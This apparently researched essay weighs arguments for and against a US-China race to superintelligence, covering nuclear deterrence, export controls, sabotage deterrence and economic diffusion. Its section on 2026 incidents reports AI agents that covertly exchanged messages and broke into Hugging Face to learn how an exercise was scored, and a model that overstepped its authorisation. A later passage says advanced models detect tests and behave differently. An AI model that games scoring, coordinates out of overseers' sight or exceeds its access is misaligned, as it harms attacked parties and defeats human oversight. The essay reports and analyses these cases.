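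To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Fearon argues that a first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, in an operation that nobody could ever test.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how demanding that is. Suppose China had 300 launchers and an American attack had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the United States would need a success rate of about 99.98 percent against each launcher.

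The calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A cyberattack on the command system might disable every launcher at once, which would greatly improve the attacker's odds. Fearon replies that governments can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that a loss of communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

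China could also make an attack harder by building decoys or keeping submarines in Qinghai Lake, where foreign navies could not hunt them. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a country could deliver its weapons by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Many of these measures do not require AGI. Some are frightening, particularly the possibility that governments would smuggle bombs into each other's cities. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore deterrence would be costly and dangerous.

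The main reply to Fearon is that a fast enough jump in AI ability would leave rivals too little time for countermeasures. An essay for the Lowy Institute claims that AGI would give the first country to build it enough of an advantage to end mutual deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even a few months might be enough if AI systems went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. Submarines take years to build, so if a superintelligence could design and produce a vast drone fleet in six months, new Chinese submarines would arrive too late.

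Fearon accepts that speed could matter for conventional forces. If China were first to get much better targeting, for instance, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, before the United States could adapt. But the leader has to turn its ideas into weapons, which involves factories, supply problems and training. In the meantime, a nervous rival could disperse its existing launchers and put out decoys.

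Fearon has the better argument about a lead of a few months, as long as factories and armed forces work roughly as they do now. He offers less of an answer to people who think superintelligence would remove the current limits on both. He compares debates about that possibility to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could do anything that physics allows, including brainwashing a rival's generals, he sees little point in racing for it, because nobody could trust even their own government with that much power.

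Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, offers a reason to hurry that does not depend on a decisive advantage. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when neither government knows what the other has, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer than a slow one. Transparency would be difficult, though, because a government that wants to win has good reasons to hide how close it is.

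### How a lead grows or shrinks

The most important way for a lead to grow is for AI to do AI research. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one when its models take over most of its research and speed it up fivefold. By the time the Chinese company reaches the same point, the American company has done research that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. Its lead is still six months, but the gap between what the two companies' models can do is much larger.

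Once AI research is automated, whether the leader stays ahead depends on how quickly research gets harder. The leader may keep pulling away if each discovery makes the next one easier, but if the easy discoveries run out, the leader slows down and the follower catches up. Computing power also matters, because a company with more chips can run more automated researchers. An opinion article in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, although it gives no source for these figures.

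Theft could quickly erase a lead. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American companies' security was so poor that China could easily steal their most important methods. China could also steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with enough computers can use to run the model. If the stolen model could do AI research, China could use it to make rapid progress of its own, perhaps with fewer precautions.

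Chinese companies can also close the gap legally. They can read published research, as American companies do, and adapt models that their rivals have released openly. Aschenbrenner mentions Yi-34B, a Chinese model with almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The better model's developer can forbid this in its terms of service but may struggle to detect it. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help others do it, as DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests.

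This creates a problem for the argument for racing, because if China can copy American progress within months, faster American research also brings China's own superintelligence closer. Aschenbrenner recognises this and wants American companies to lock down their secrets, which they have not yet done.

### How far ahead the United States is

Trump says the United States is leading China "by a lot". Two estimates from 2026 suggest a lead of months rather than years, but neither measures the whole gap between the countries.

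In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This is an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States, though people often use it that way because Chinese companies release so many of their strongest models openly. The estimate would miss a Chinese model that its developer kept private, and an excellent open model from an American company would make China look closer than it was. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The gap in other areas, such as biology, could be much larger.

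American companies may also have better models that they have not released. And a gap in model ability does not measure how many copies each country can run, or how well its armed forces can use them. Bauschard asks whether a supposed lead exists outside the benchmark, whether the country can deploy the technology on a large scale, and whether the lead will survive the next model release. A five-month lead in finding flaws in the software that runs power grids could be serious, though the same lead on a maths test might have no military effect.

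Even if only roughly right, these estimates are a problem for the argument that a lead makes AI development safer. Aschenbrenner's example of a sensible precaution is a six-month delay, which could use up the entire American lead. Amodei's position is even harder to reconcile with the estimates, because he wants an extra year or two for safety research but would let American companies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If the gap is four to seven months, his plan needs either a much longer lead or a slowdown in China as well.

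### What the winner would do

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous American essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing to explain what happens after they win and what the United States would do with its lead. He supposes that the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. The Chinese government then realises its mistake and starts a crash programme, which goes faster because China knows that AGI is possible and can copy the American version.

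Gwern lists some ways the United States could use its lead. It could hack Chinese AI projects to hold them back, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and authorise air strikes on China, or license the technology to Beijing. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent before China's AGIs arrived. He suspects that most supporters of racing have no plan, or have one that no president would carry out. He rejects "ask the AGI" as an answer because a clever adviser cannot help a government unwilling to do anything that would work.

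Aschenbrenner outlines a plan in which the United States would use its lead to impose safety rules on the rest of the world, offering help with peaceful uses of AI in return for limits on dangerous ones. He says this is how the United States dealt with nuclear weapons, and that no other approach has worked. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China tested one in 1964, both before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty, which the Soviet Union supported, helped stop many other countries from getting the bomb. It is a much better precedent for the United States and China jointly restraining other countries than for the United States restraining China.

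The United States could instead try to keep China from ever catching up by using the AGI to develop better AI. This answers Gwern if AI research keeps accelerating. But it conflicts with the fifth premise, because the United States cannot slow down for safety and pull further ahead at the same time. It would also give China a strong reason to attack before the gap became permanent.

A more modest plan would be to spend the year on defence. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best protection against careless or malicious ones. They could repair weaknesses in software or help to develop vaccines, and those improvements would still help after China caught up. This is the most convincing of the answers, partly because it doesn't require bombing or coercing China. But it justifies much less than the original argument does, because a year's head start on defence, though useful,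 is not a decisive advantage and may not be worth a reckless race.

Gwern also asks who would make these decisions. The president at the time will have the authority, though those who argue for a lead now may imagine themselves using it wisely. Aschenbrenner concedes that superintelligence would bring a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and hopes the American constitutional tradition would be strong enough to resist it.

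### Export controls as a way to keep the lead

If a lead is so valuable, it makes sense to keep a rival from catching up. Governments can control advanced chips more easily than ideas because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. A shortage of chips limits which models a country can train and how many automated researchers it can run. Amodei therefore wants to keep restricting sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and he also wants measures against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In January 2026 he compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as TBPN Digest reported in *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026).

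Amodei argues that if export controls delay China by an extra six months, American companies can slow down and spend another six months on safety without losing their lead. Beijing is likely to see the controls as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, which would make it harder to reach the agreements he also wants.

The evidence on how well the controls work is mixed. If the Korea Times figures are roughly right, the United States has five times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent machines abroad, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily get what they needed at home. But the Institute for Progress estimates that those two routes supply more than two-fifths of China's AI computing power, so Chinese companies are getting around the controls on a large scale. And if the measured gap of a few months between American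 and Chinese models is a fair guide, American companies have not turned their large advantage in chips into an equally large one in models.

None of this shows how wide the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese models might have caught up, or they might be where they are now. China's progress could also reflect efficient engineering, distillation or chips that companies bought before the rules tightened. The November 2026 rule on remote access may be a better test. If it cuts off much of the rented computing power and Chinese models then fall further behind, that would be good evidence that chips matter as much as Amodei thinks.

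Aschenbrenner did not expect export controls to be enough. In 2024 he thought China could probably make adequate AI chips with older manufacturing methods, and that a Huawei chip was only two to three times worse per dollar than its Nvidia equivalent. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit on the largest data centres, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. If he is right, the controls can delay China, but a government that wants a lasting lead will also have to protect its companies' secrets and build many power stations.

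## The case that a race to superintelligence has no winner

Arguments for being first to superintelligence assume that the country that builds it could control it. Max Tegmark, whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, thinks that is unlikely. In his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose disastrously if either reaches superintelligence, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

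Tegmark expects that if the United States and its allies rush to build AGI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. He also thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The first country to finish would therefore probably have a system it could not control, and that system would take power from both the American and Chinese governments.

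Most of Tegmark's evidence concerns the state of research in 2024. Developers were training language models not to say harmful things, which he distinguished from training them not to want harmful things. He compared it to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because a company with a plan would want its rivals to have it too, in case one of them won the race. But companies have a reason to keep such a plan secret, since methods for controlling a model often make it more useful to customers. And the lack of a plan in 2024 does not show that nobody will find one. If someone finds one in time, the contest becomes an ordinary arms race, which one side can win.

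### Competing over tools

Tegmark wants countries to compete over "tool AI" rather than AGI. By tool AI he means AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, such as self-driving cars and the protein research that won a Nobel Prize. He thinks these tools can provide almost everything people now want from AI, and that AGI would add too little to justify the danger.

Under Tegmark's plan, each country would set legal safety standards for AI, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft, with stricter rules for riskier products. The developer of an AGI would have to show with numbers that the system was safe. Tegmark cites the standards for jet engines, which must have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing per hour, and for nuclear reactors, which must have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of a meltdown per year. A company could not release an AGI until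 it met a similar standard. The rules would also restrict development, as existing rules do for research that could start a pandemic. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

One objection is that tools are hard to separate from general systems. A model that writes software for a bank can also write software for training a better model. Tegmark's definition depends on whether people can control a system, which they may not know until they have used it for some time. Many people use OpenAI's models as tools, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's models too. Regulators would also struggle to ban the most worrying use of AI, which is to build better AI. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found it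 hard to say what counts as a system improving itself.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) offers a partial answer. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail, because the civilian and military uses of general-purpose systems look nearly the same. But they expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which would make it easier to detect. A rule based on the size of a training run would be easier to enforce than one based on the difference between a tool and an agent. They acknowledge that such a rule would stop working if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

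Tegmark's comparison with medicines also has a weakness. A government gives up very little by keeping a dangerous drug off the market, but one that expects AGI to bring military dominance would give up much more by banning it, and might exempt its own armed forces. National standards would hold only if leaders already agreed with Tegmark that they could not control AGI.

### The argument from the racers' own premises

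Katzke and Futerman try to persuade people who do not share Tegmark's pessimism. They accept, as supporters of a race must, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a country would have to get past three barriers to win: a war to stop its project, the loss of control of its system, and the collapse of its own democracy.

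The argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that it would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because with gradual progress other countries could keep up or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Anyone who doubts that it could, as Fearon does, can reject the whole argument, but also gives up the main reason to race.

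### Preventive war

If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would lose its main protection against the United States as soon as the system was ready. Katzke and Futerman infer that Beijing would have a strong reason to attack the project before then. It could start with a cyberattack or with conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping Washington would not start a nuclear war in response. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

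They consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but in that case it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide the project, but its energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, which would require a race so close that neither country had time to spare for safety. Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the system, the United States gains little lead by building it, and if they cannot, China has more reason to use force.

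Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would attack. They warn that a country that races could be overtaken, set off a war, or lose control of its AI. But they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. They think the risk of war would be much higher if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to prevent a decisive shift in power.

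Katzke and Futerman's argument also contains a tension. China can attack only if it has some warning, but a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap. Beijing might not notice a leap that took a few weeks in time to attack, while one that took several years would give it time to catch up as well as to attack. Preventive war is therefore less likely in the fastest race, but that race is still unsafe because developers are most likely to lose control of a system that improves within weeks.

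War could also start by mistake. Rendall and colleagues note that a government can count its rival's missiles but not its AI capabilities, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a country would be quicker to launch if it believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find its nuclear submarines. These routes to war seem more likely than the one Katzke and Futerman describe, because they don't require anyone to deliberately bomb a data centre.

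### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could prevent a race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that each country would be ready to sabotage any rival project racing towards superintelligence. It could begin by secretly disrupting the project, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. If both governments expected this, neither would gain by starting such a project.

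*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why anyone would need such a threat. It gives a formula for how valuable the prize from a nuclear first strike would have to be before the strike was worth the risk:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. With a 90 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth about 122 to justify a strike. With a 10 percent chance, it must be worth 9,100, so almost any government would wait. The same work argues that nothing similar restrains a race to AGI, because a country that has lost the race completely cannot retaliate. Under MAIM, rivals would supply the missing threat by punishing the leader before it finished.

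The threat works only if each country can see how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, identifies a related assumption that there is some level of progress a rival can detect and interrupt in time to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans.

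It is hard to say where that level would be. One researcher says in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, China could count the chips in an American data centre, but it would learn little from the count about a new algorithm that made each chip ten times more useful.

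Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Attacks on large data centres do not stop people from improving algorithms and chips, and with enough improvement, developers will no longer need large data centres. In the meantime, companies may get much better at keeping out hackers. That would make deterrence more dangerous, because missiles would be the only threat left. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training a secret system might then fire missiles at the rival's data centre. Deterrence could also fail if one leader did not believe the other would attack.

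They do not reject the idea of mutual sabotage, partly because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which is more likely to cause one. A delay of several years would also give researchers time to work on control. But governments constantly preparing to sabotage each other would want AI systems that are good at seeking power over an opponent, and training AI systems to do that is worrying.

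Critics and supporters also disagree about who would be the aggressor. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the country seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that a rival may sabotage its project in self-defence. This is a reasonable moral defence of the threat, but it does not make the threat safer to carry out, because an American president whose data centres had been sabotaged would probably not see it as self-defence.

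### Loss of control

A system that could overpower every army in the world would be a catastrophe if nobody could control it. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that the more military power the racers expect from superintelligence, the more they have to fear from losing control of it.

They also argue that seeking a decisive advantage makes a country more likely to lose control of its AI. The winning system would have to defeat rivals' AI systems as well as their soldiers, so it would probably have to improve extremely fast. Methods that controlled its weaker predecessors might no longer work, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. The race would also encourage both countries to move people and computing power away from safety research.

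The argument about severity is convincing, but the one about likelihood shows less than Katzke and Futerman claim. They say they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, yet they end the same discussion by calling the probability high. They have shown only that a race would make it higher. If a race raised the risk tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, many governments would still accept the higher risk.

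Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith to explain how racing adds to the risk. A developer has a "safety range", which is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", which is the highest level it has reached. Development becomes dangerous when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. Tests can warn the developer that this is about to happen, but the warning helps only if the developer can stop, and a race makes stopping harder.

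If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on having advanced models to study, and that AI systems will eventually do much of the research themselves. Both points may be true, but AI systems doing the research would also have half as much time at each level of capability. A race could make up for this by bringing in more money for safety, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect most of the extra effort to go into capabilities.

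Rendall and colleagues explain why controlling a very capable system might be hard. Training rewards a system for what it does, and its developers often cannot tell why it does it. A system could behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave very differently elsewhere. Tests may not reveal this, because the most advanced models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. A system could harm people without hating them, as in Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill.

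They also answer Fearon, who sees little point in analysing a technology that, by definition, nobody can yet imagine. They reply that viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. That is a good reason not to ignore superintelligence, but it does not help estimate how likely people are to lose control of it.

### The incidents of 2026

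The best evidence available in late 2026 comes from systems well short of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's and METR's investigations of the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn a reward. The AI agents behind the break-in were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity exercise. According to the August 2026 report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, they found a way to exchange messages and seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the exercise was scored. OpenAI reported that it did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

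In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These incidents make part of the argument for restraint more credible. OpenAI took days to realise what its agents had done, and a faster or better hidden attack by more capable agents could do much more damage before it was noticed. The agents also cooperated, so a developer cannot assume that a group of AI systems is safe just because each one behaves well alone.

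But these two incidents do not show that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. OpenAI contained its agents once it had identified them. Trying to understand a scoring system is also far from having a lasting goal of taking over the world, although the same tendency might become dangerous in a more capable system. Researchers can study these failures and may learn to prevent them, or may learn to prevent only the ones they can see. Two incidents are too few to tell which is more likely.

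The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra supports both sides. OpenAI behaved as a careful developer should when it found the problem before releasing the model and gave up some revenue to avoid the risk. But the same decision may be harder to make when a government believes that a two-month delay would let its enemy win.

### Concentration of power at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could end the liberal democracy that supporters of racing want to protect from China. Whoever controlled a system able to overpower China, whether a company, the head of a project or part of the national security establishment, could also use it to stage a coup that other Americans could not resist. A race would make this more likely because the project would have to be fast and secret, leaving the public little chance to decide who should control the system or which orders it should refuse.

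A country's decisive advantage abroad need not give one person a decisive advantage at home. Congress could require several institutions to approve important commands, and developers could try to train the system to refuse unconstitutional ones. But a country in a race would have little time to design these safeguards. An American who thinks Chinese superintelligence would certainly bring dictatorship might still prefer an American system that carries only a risk of it.

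Concentration of power is also a weaker deterrent than war or loss of control, because the leaders deciding whether to race might benefit from it. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments put the survival of the state first, but a president who gained unlimited power would not see that as losing, and neither would a leader who was already a dictator. Citizens have a much stronger reason than their leaders to oppose a race on these grounds.

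### Dangers that would outlast the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a country that finished first and controlled its system would not be safe. They list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as killing at least 100 million people or doing something comparably bad. Three are familiar: AI systems seizing power, people using AI to seize power, and preventive war. The other two are slower. Rapid changes could weaken one institution after another until society collapsed, or people could hand over more and more decisions to obedient AI systems until nobody could take them back.

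Better technical control would directly solve only the first of these problems. The others need laws, agreements between governments and institutional changes, which a faster computer cannot produce. Legislatures need time to debate, especially in democracies. The dangers would also remain after the first AGI, since people could misuse a later system or lose control of it. This argument works well against the view that the race ends once one country has a controllable system. It is weaker against someone who expects that system to help design the laws and negotiate the agreements, although people would still have to accept them.

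Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much the winner would gain. A very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, but not over a country whose AI is only slightly less advanced. They summarise their case by changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, where only the order of the payoffs matters.

| What happens | Payoffs according to supporters of racing | Payoffs according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
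|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One country races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a country that races alone does no better than it would under joint restraint. But it also does no worse, and if its rival races, it does better by racing too. With these payoffs, a government that could not influence its rival would therefore still race.

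Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on the claim that American restraint can make China less likely to race. They wrote in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing fairly little in it and companies were giving many models away. If so, an American sprint could provoke the Chinese sprint that Americans fear. Suppose the numbers in the table measure how much each outcome is worth, and that American restraint would cut the chance of China racing from 90 percent to 30 percent. Holding back would then be worth 2.1 to the United States on average, and racing would be worth 1.2. If restraint cut the chance only to 70 percent, holding back would be worth 0.9, and racing would be better. They do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

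### When the gamble would be worth taking

Supporters of a race can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still want to build it. Their most optimistic argument is that researchers may learn to control it. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI does or does not threaten human survival. In a survey of AI researchers the same year, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But an AI system that seeks power may not get it, so this figure is not an estimate of how likely people are to lose control.

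Another reply is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be the most careful country. This is a good argument if the leader is careful and has enough of a lead to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to slow down. They also point out that the least cautious developer could decide what happens to everyone, so one country's care may not be enough.

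The hardest objection to answer is that a small chance of disaster may be better than a larger chance of subjugation. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders believe that if they build superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it, and that if they don't, there is a 20 percent chance China will build it. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so they choose the smaller risk and build it.

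The example leaves out war. If the race also had a 15 percent chance of causing a war that was just as bad, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5 percent. Building superintelligence would then carry a 23.5 percent risk of disaster, and the United States would do better to hold back.

The decision also depends on how bad subjugation would be compared with extinction. During the Second World War, some physicists worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. A reader who commented on *The Hopium Wars* thought Tegmark and Amodei's real disagreement was over this comparison, and guessed that Amodei considered permanent authoritarianism much more likely than human extinction.

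The table shows the highest risk of losing control at which building superintelligence would still be the better choice. It uses invented numbers and leaves out war. It also assumes that an American system would stop China from building its own, and that a Chinese system would be as likely as an American one to escape control.

| How bad is subjugation, compared with losing control? | If China has a 20 percent chance of building it when America holds back | If China has an 80 percent chance |
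|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| Half as bad | 11 percent | 67 percent |
| One-tenth as bad | 2 percent | 29 percent |

Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent should build superintelligence in every case in the table, while someone who puts it at 90 percent, as Tegmark's argument suggests, should never build it. For estimates in between, the decision depends heavily on what China is likely to do. If subjugation is half as bad as losing control, a 30 percent risk is far too high when China will probably hold back, but acceptable when China will probably go ahead.

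The same is true of the argument about a careful leader. Suppose subjugation is half as bad as losing control, and a Chinese system would be twice as likely to escape as an American one. If China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence, the doubled chance of escape raises the risk of losing control that the United States should accept only from 11 percent to 12.5 percent. If China has an 80 percent chance, the United States should build first even at a 50 percent risk of losing control, because a Chinese system would then be certain to escape.

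## The case for competing over adoption across the economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong race. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), he contrasts an "innovation sprint" towards AGI with a "diffusion marathon", in which the two countries spread AI through their economies over decades. He expects the marathon to decide which of them is stronger. People on both sides of the argument about superintelligence, by contrast, tend to assume that the most important question is who, if anyone, builds it first.

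### Why the inventor may not gain most

Ding's theory, from his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies. In a podcast interview for EIG (2024), a Washington policy group, he gives electric vehicles as an example of an important technology that isn't general-purpose, because their only real use is transport.

The complementary changes that electricity needed took a long time. A nineteenth-century factory typically had one steam engine, which powered the machines through long ceiling shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this often meant putting up a new building and finding engineers who knew how to design it. Ding says that American productivity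 did not benefit until four decades after the first electric dynamo appeared.

An older theory holds that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, which scholars call leading sectors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had come to dominate through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The two theories imply different government policies.

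| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where growth comes from | A few new industries | Many industries, including old ones |
| When the advantage appears | Early, while the inventor has few competitors | Decades later, after slow changes in how people work |
| What the most successful country does | Invents first and keeps rivals out | Adopts more widely than its rivals |
| Whom it needs to train | Outstanding scientists | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

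Suppose a new technology raises the output of any firm that uses it by 20 percent. Country A invents it, but only 40 percent of its economy ever adopts it, so its output rises by 8 percent. Country B starts three years later and reaches 80 percent, so its output rises by 16 percent. After trailing for a few years, country B has the larger gain every year. This assumes that B can get the technology, which is usually true of old inventions but may not be true of the best AI models if their owners refuse to sell access.

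Ding therefore thinks people measure technological strength badly. They count leading laboratories, top universities and highly cited papers, which show how well a country invents. He wants to know whether a breakthrough from one of those laboratories or universities reaches a small firm in Iowa or in Qinghai, a poor inland province of China.

Such a firm needs somebody who can make the technology work there. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, distinguishes AI researchers, who may earn millions of dollars a year designing new models, from people with applied AI skills, who could fit an existing model into the work of a midsize civil engineering company in Alabama. Ding calls the institutions that produce the second group "skill infrastructure". This infrastructure includes universities, technical colleges, professional associations that agree on standards,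 and the links through which companies and universities share what they learn.

### The United States and Germany before 1914

In 1870 Britain was the richest large economy, and over the next four decades Germany and the United States both challenged it. Germany had excellent prospects according to the leading-sector theory. Its companies came to make nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, and firms such as Siemens were among the leaders in electrical equipment. Ambitious American chemists trained at German universities.

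Ding argues that the United States owed its success to the less glamorous spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts. A craftsman who built a lock or a gun by hand filed each piece until it fitted its neighbours, so a part from one gun might not fit another. Machine tools could cut metal precisely enough to make the parts interchangeable. American armouries developed the method for firearms. Manufacturers then used it for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, and a milling machine improved for one product was often useful for the others.

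Other countries had machine tools too, and British engineers had invented some of the most important ones, but American industry used them more. Ding cites an estimate that American industry had more than twice as much machine power per worker as British or German industry in the first decade of the twentieth century.

Ding attributes much of this difference to training and standards. From 1862 the federal government gave states land to pay for colleges that taught "agriculture and the mechanic arts", and these colleges, along with technical institutes, produced many mechanical engineers who were competent rather than brilliant. In 1864 William Sellers, a Philadelphia machine-tool maker, proposed a standard screw thread, so that a bolt from one workshop would fit a nut from another. Germany also had very good technical schools, but Ding thinks it did less to spread this kind of skill through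 ordinary industry.

The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person, a rough measure of productivity, show the result in 1990 dollars.

| | 1870 | 1913 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,190 | 4,921 | 1.0 percent |
| United States | 2,445 | 5,301 | 1.8 percent |
| Germany | 1,839 | 3,648 | 1.6 percent |

If leadership in chemicals was decisive, it is hard to explain why the United States overtook Britain when Germany, the leader in chemicals, did not. But Germany grew almost as fast as the United States. The figures therefore suggest that a country can become the richest without leading in the most advanced science, more than they suggest that leading in it is a mistake.

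The First World War also showed what a leading sector could do. American textile mills ran short of dye when the war cut off German supplies, and the United States took years to build a comparable industry. German chemists had already learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, so Germany could keep making explosives after the British navy stopped its imports of Chilean nitrate. Germany's lead in chemicals had not made it the richest country, but probably prolonged the war.

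### How much a few cases can show

Ding's book has two other main cases. He credits Britain's rise in the first Industrial Revolution to the use of iron machinery in many trades, more than to its famous inventions in textiles. Its rivals had better schools for elite scientists and engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught practical skills to far more people. In the late twentieth century, Japan led the world in consumer electronics and for a time in memory chips, but it never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely.

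Three cases cannot rule out other explanations, particularly as the United States is the winner in two of them. It also had a huge domestic market, abundant coal and land, and millions of immigrants, any of which could have raised its productivity and encouraged firms to buy machines. The choice of technologies also involves some hindsight, because it is easier to identify machine tools as the one that mattered before 1914 once we know which country did well.

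The book combines case studies with statistical analysis, according to the University of Oxford's description of it. The analysis examines whether countries that train more software engineers make more use of computers. This is a good test of the link between skills and adoption, but it provides much less evidence about whether adoption then makes one great power stronger than another.

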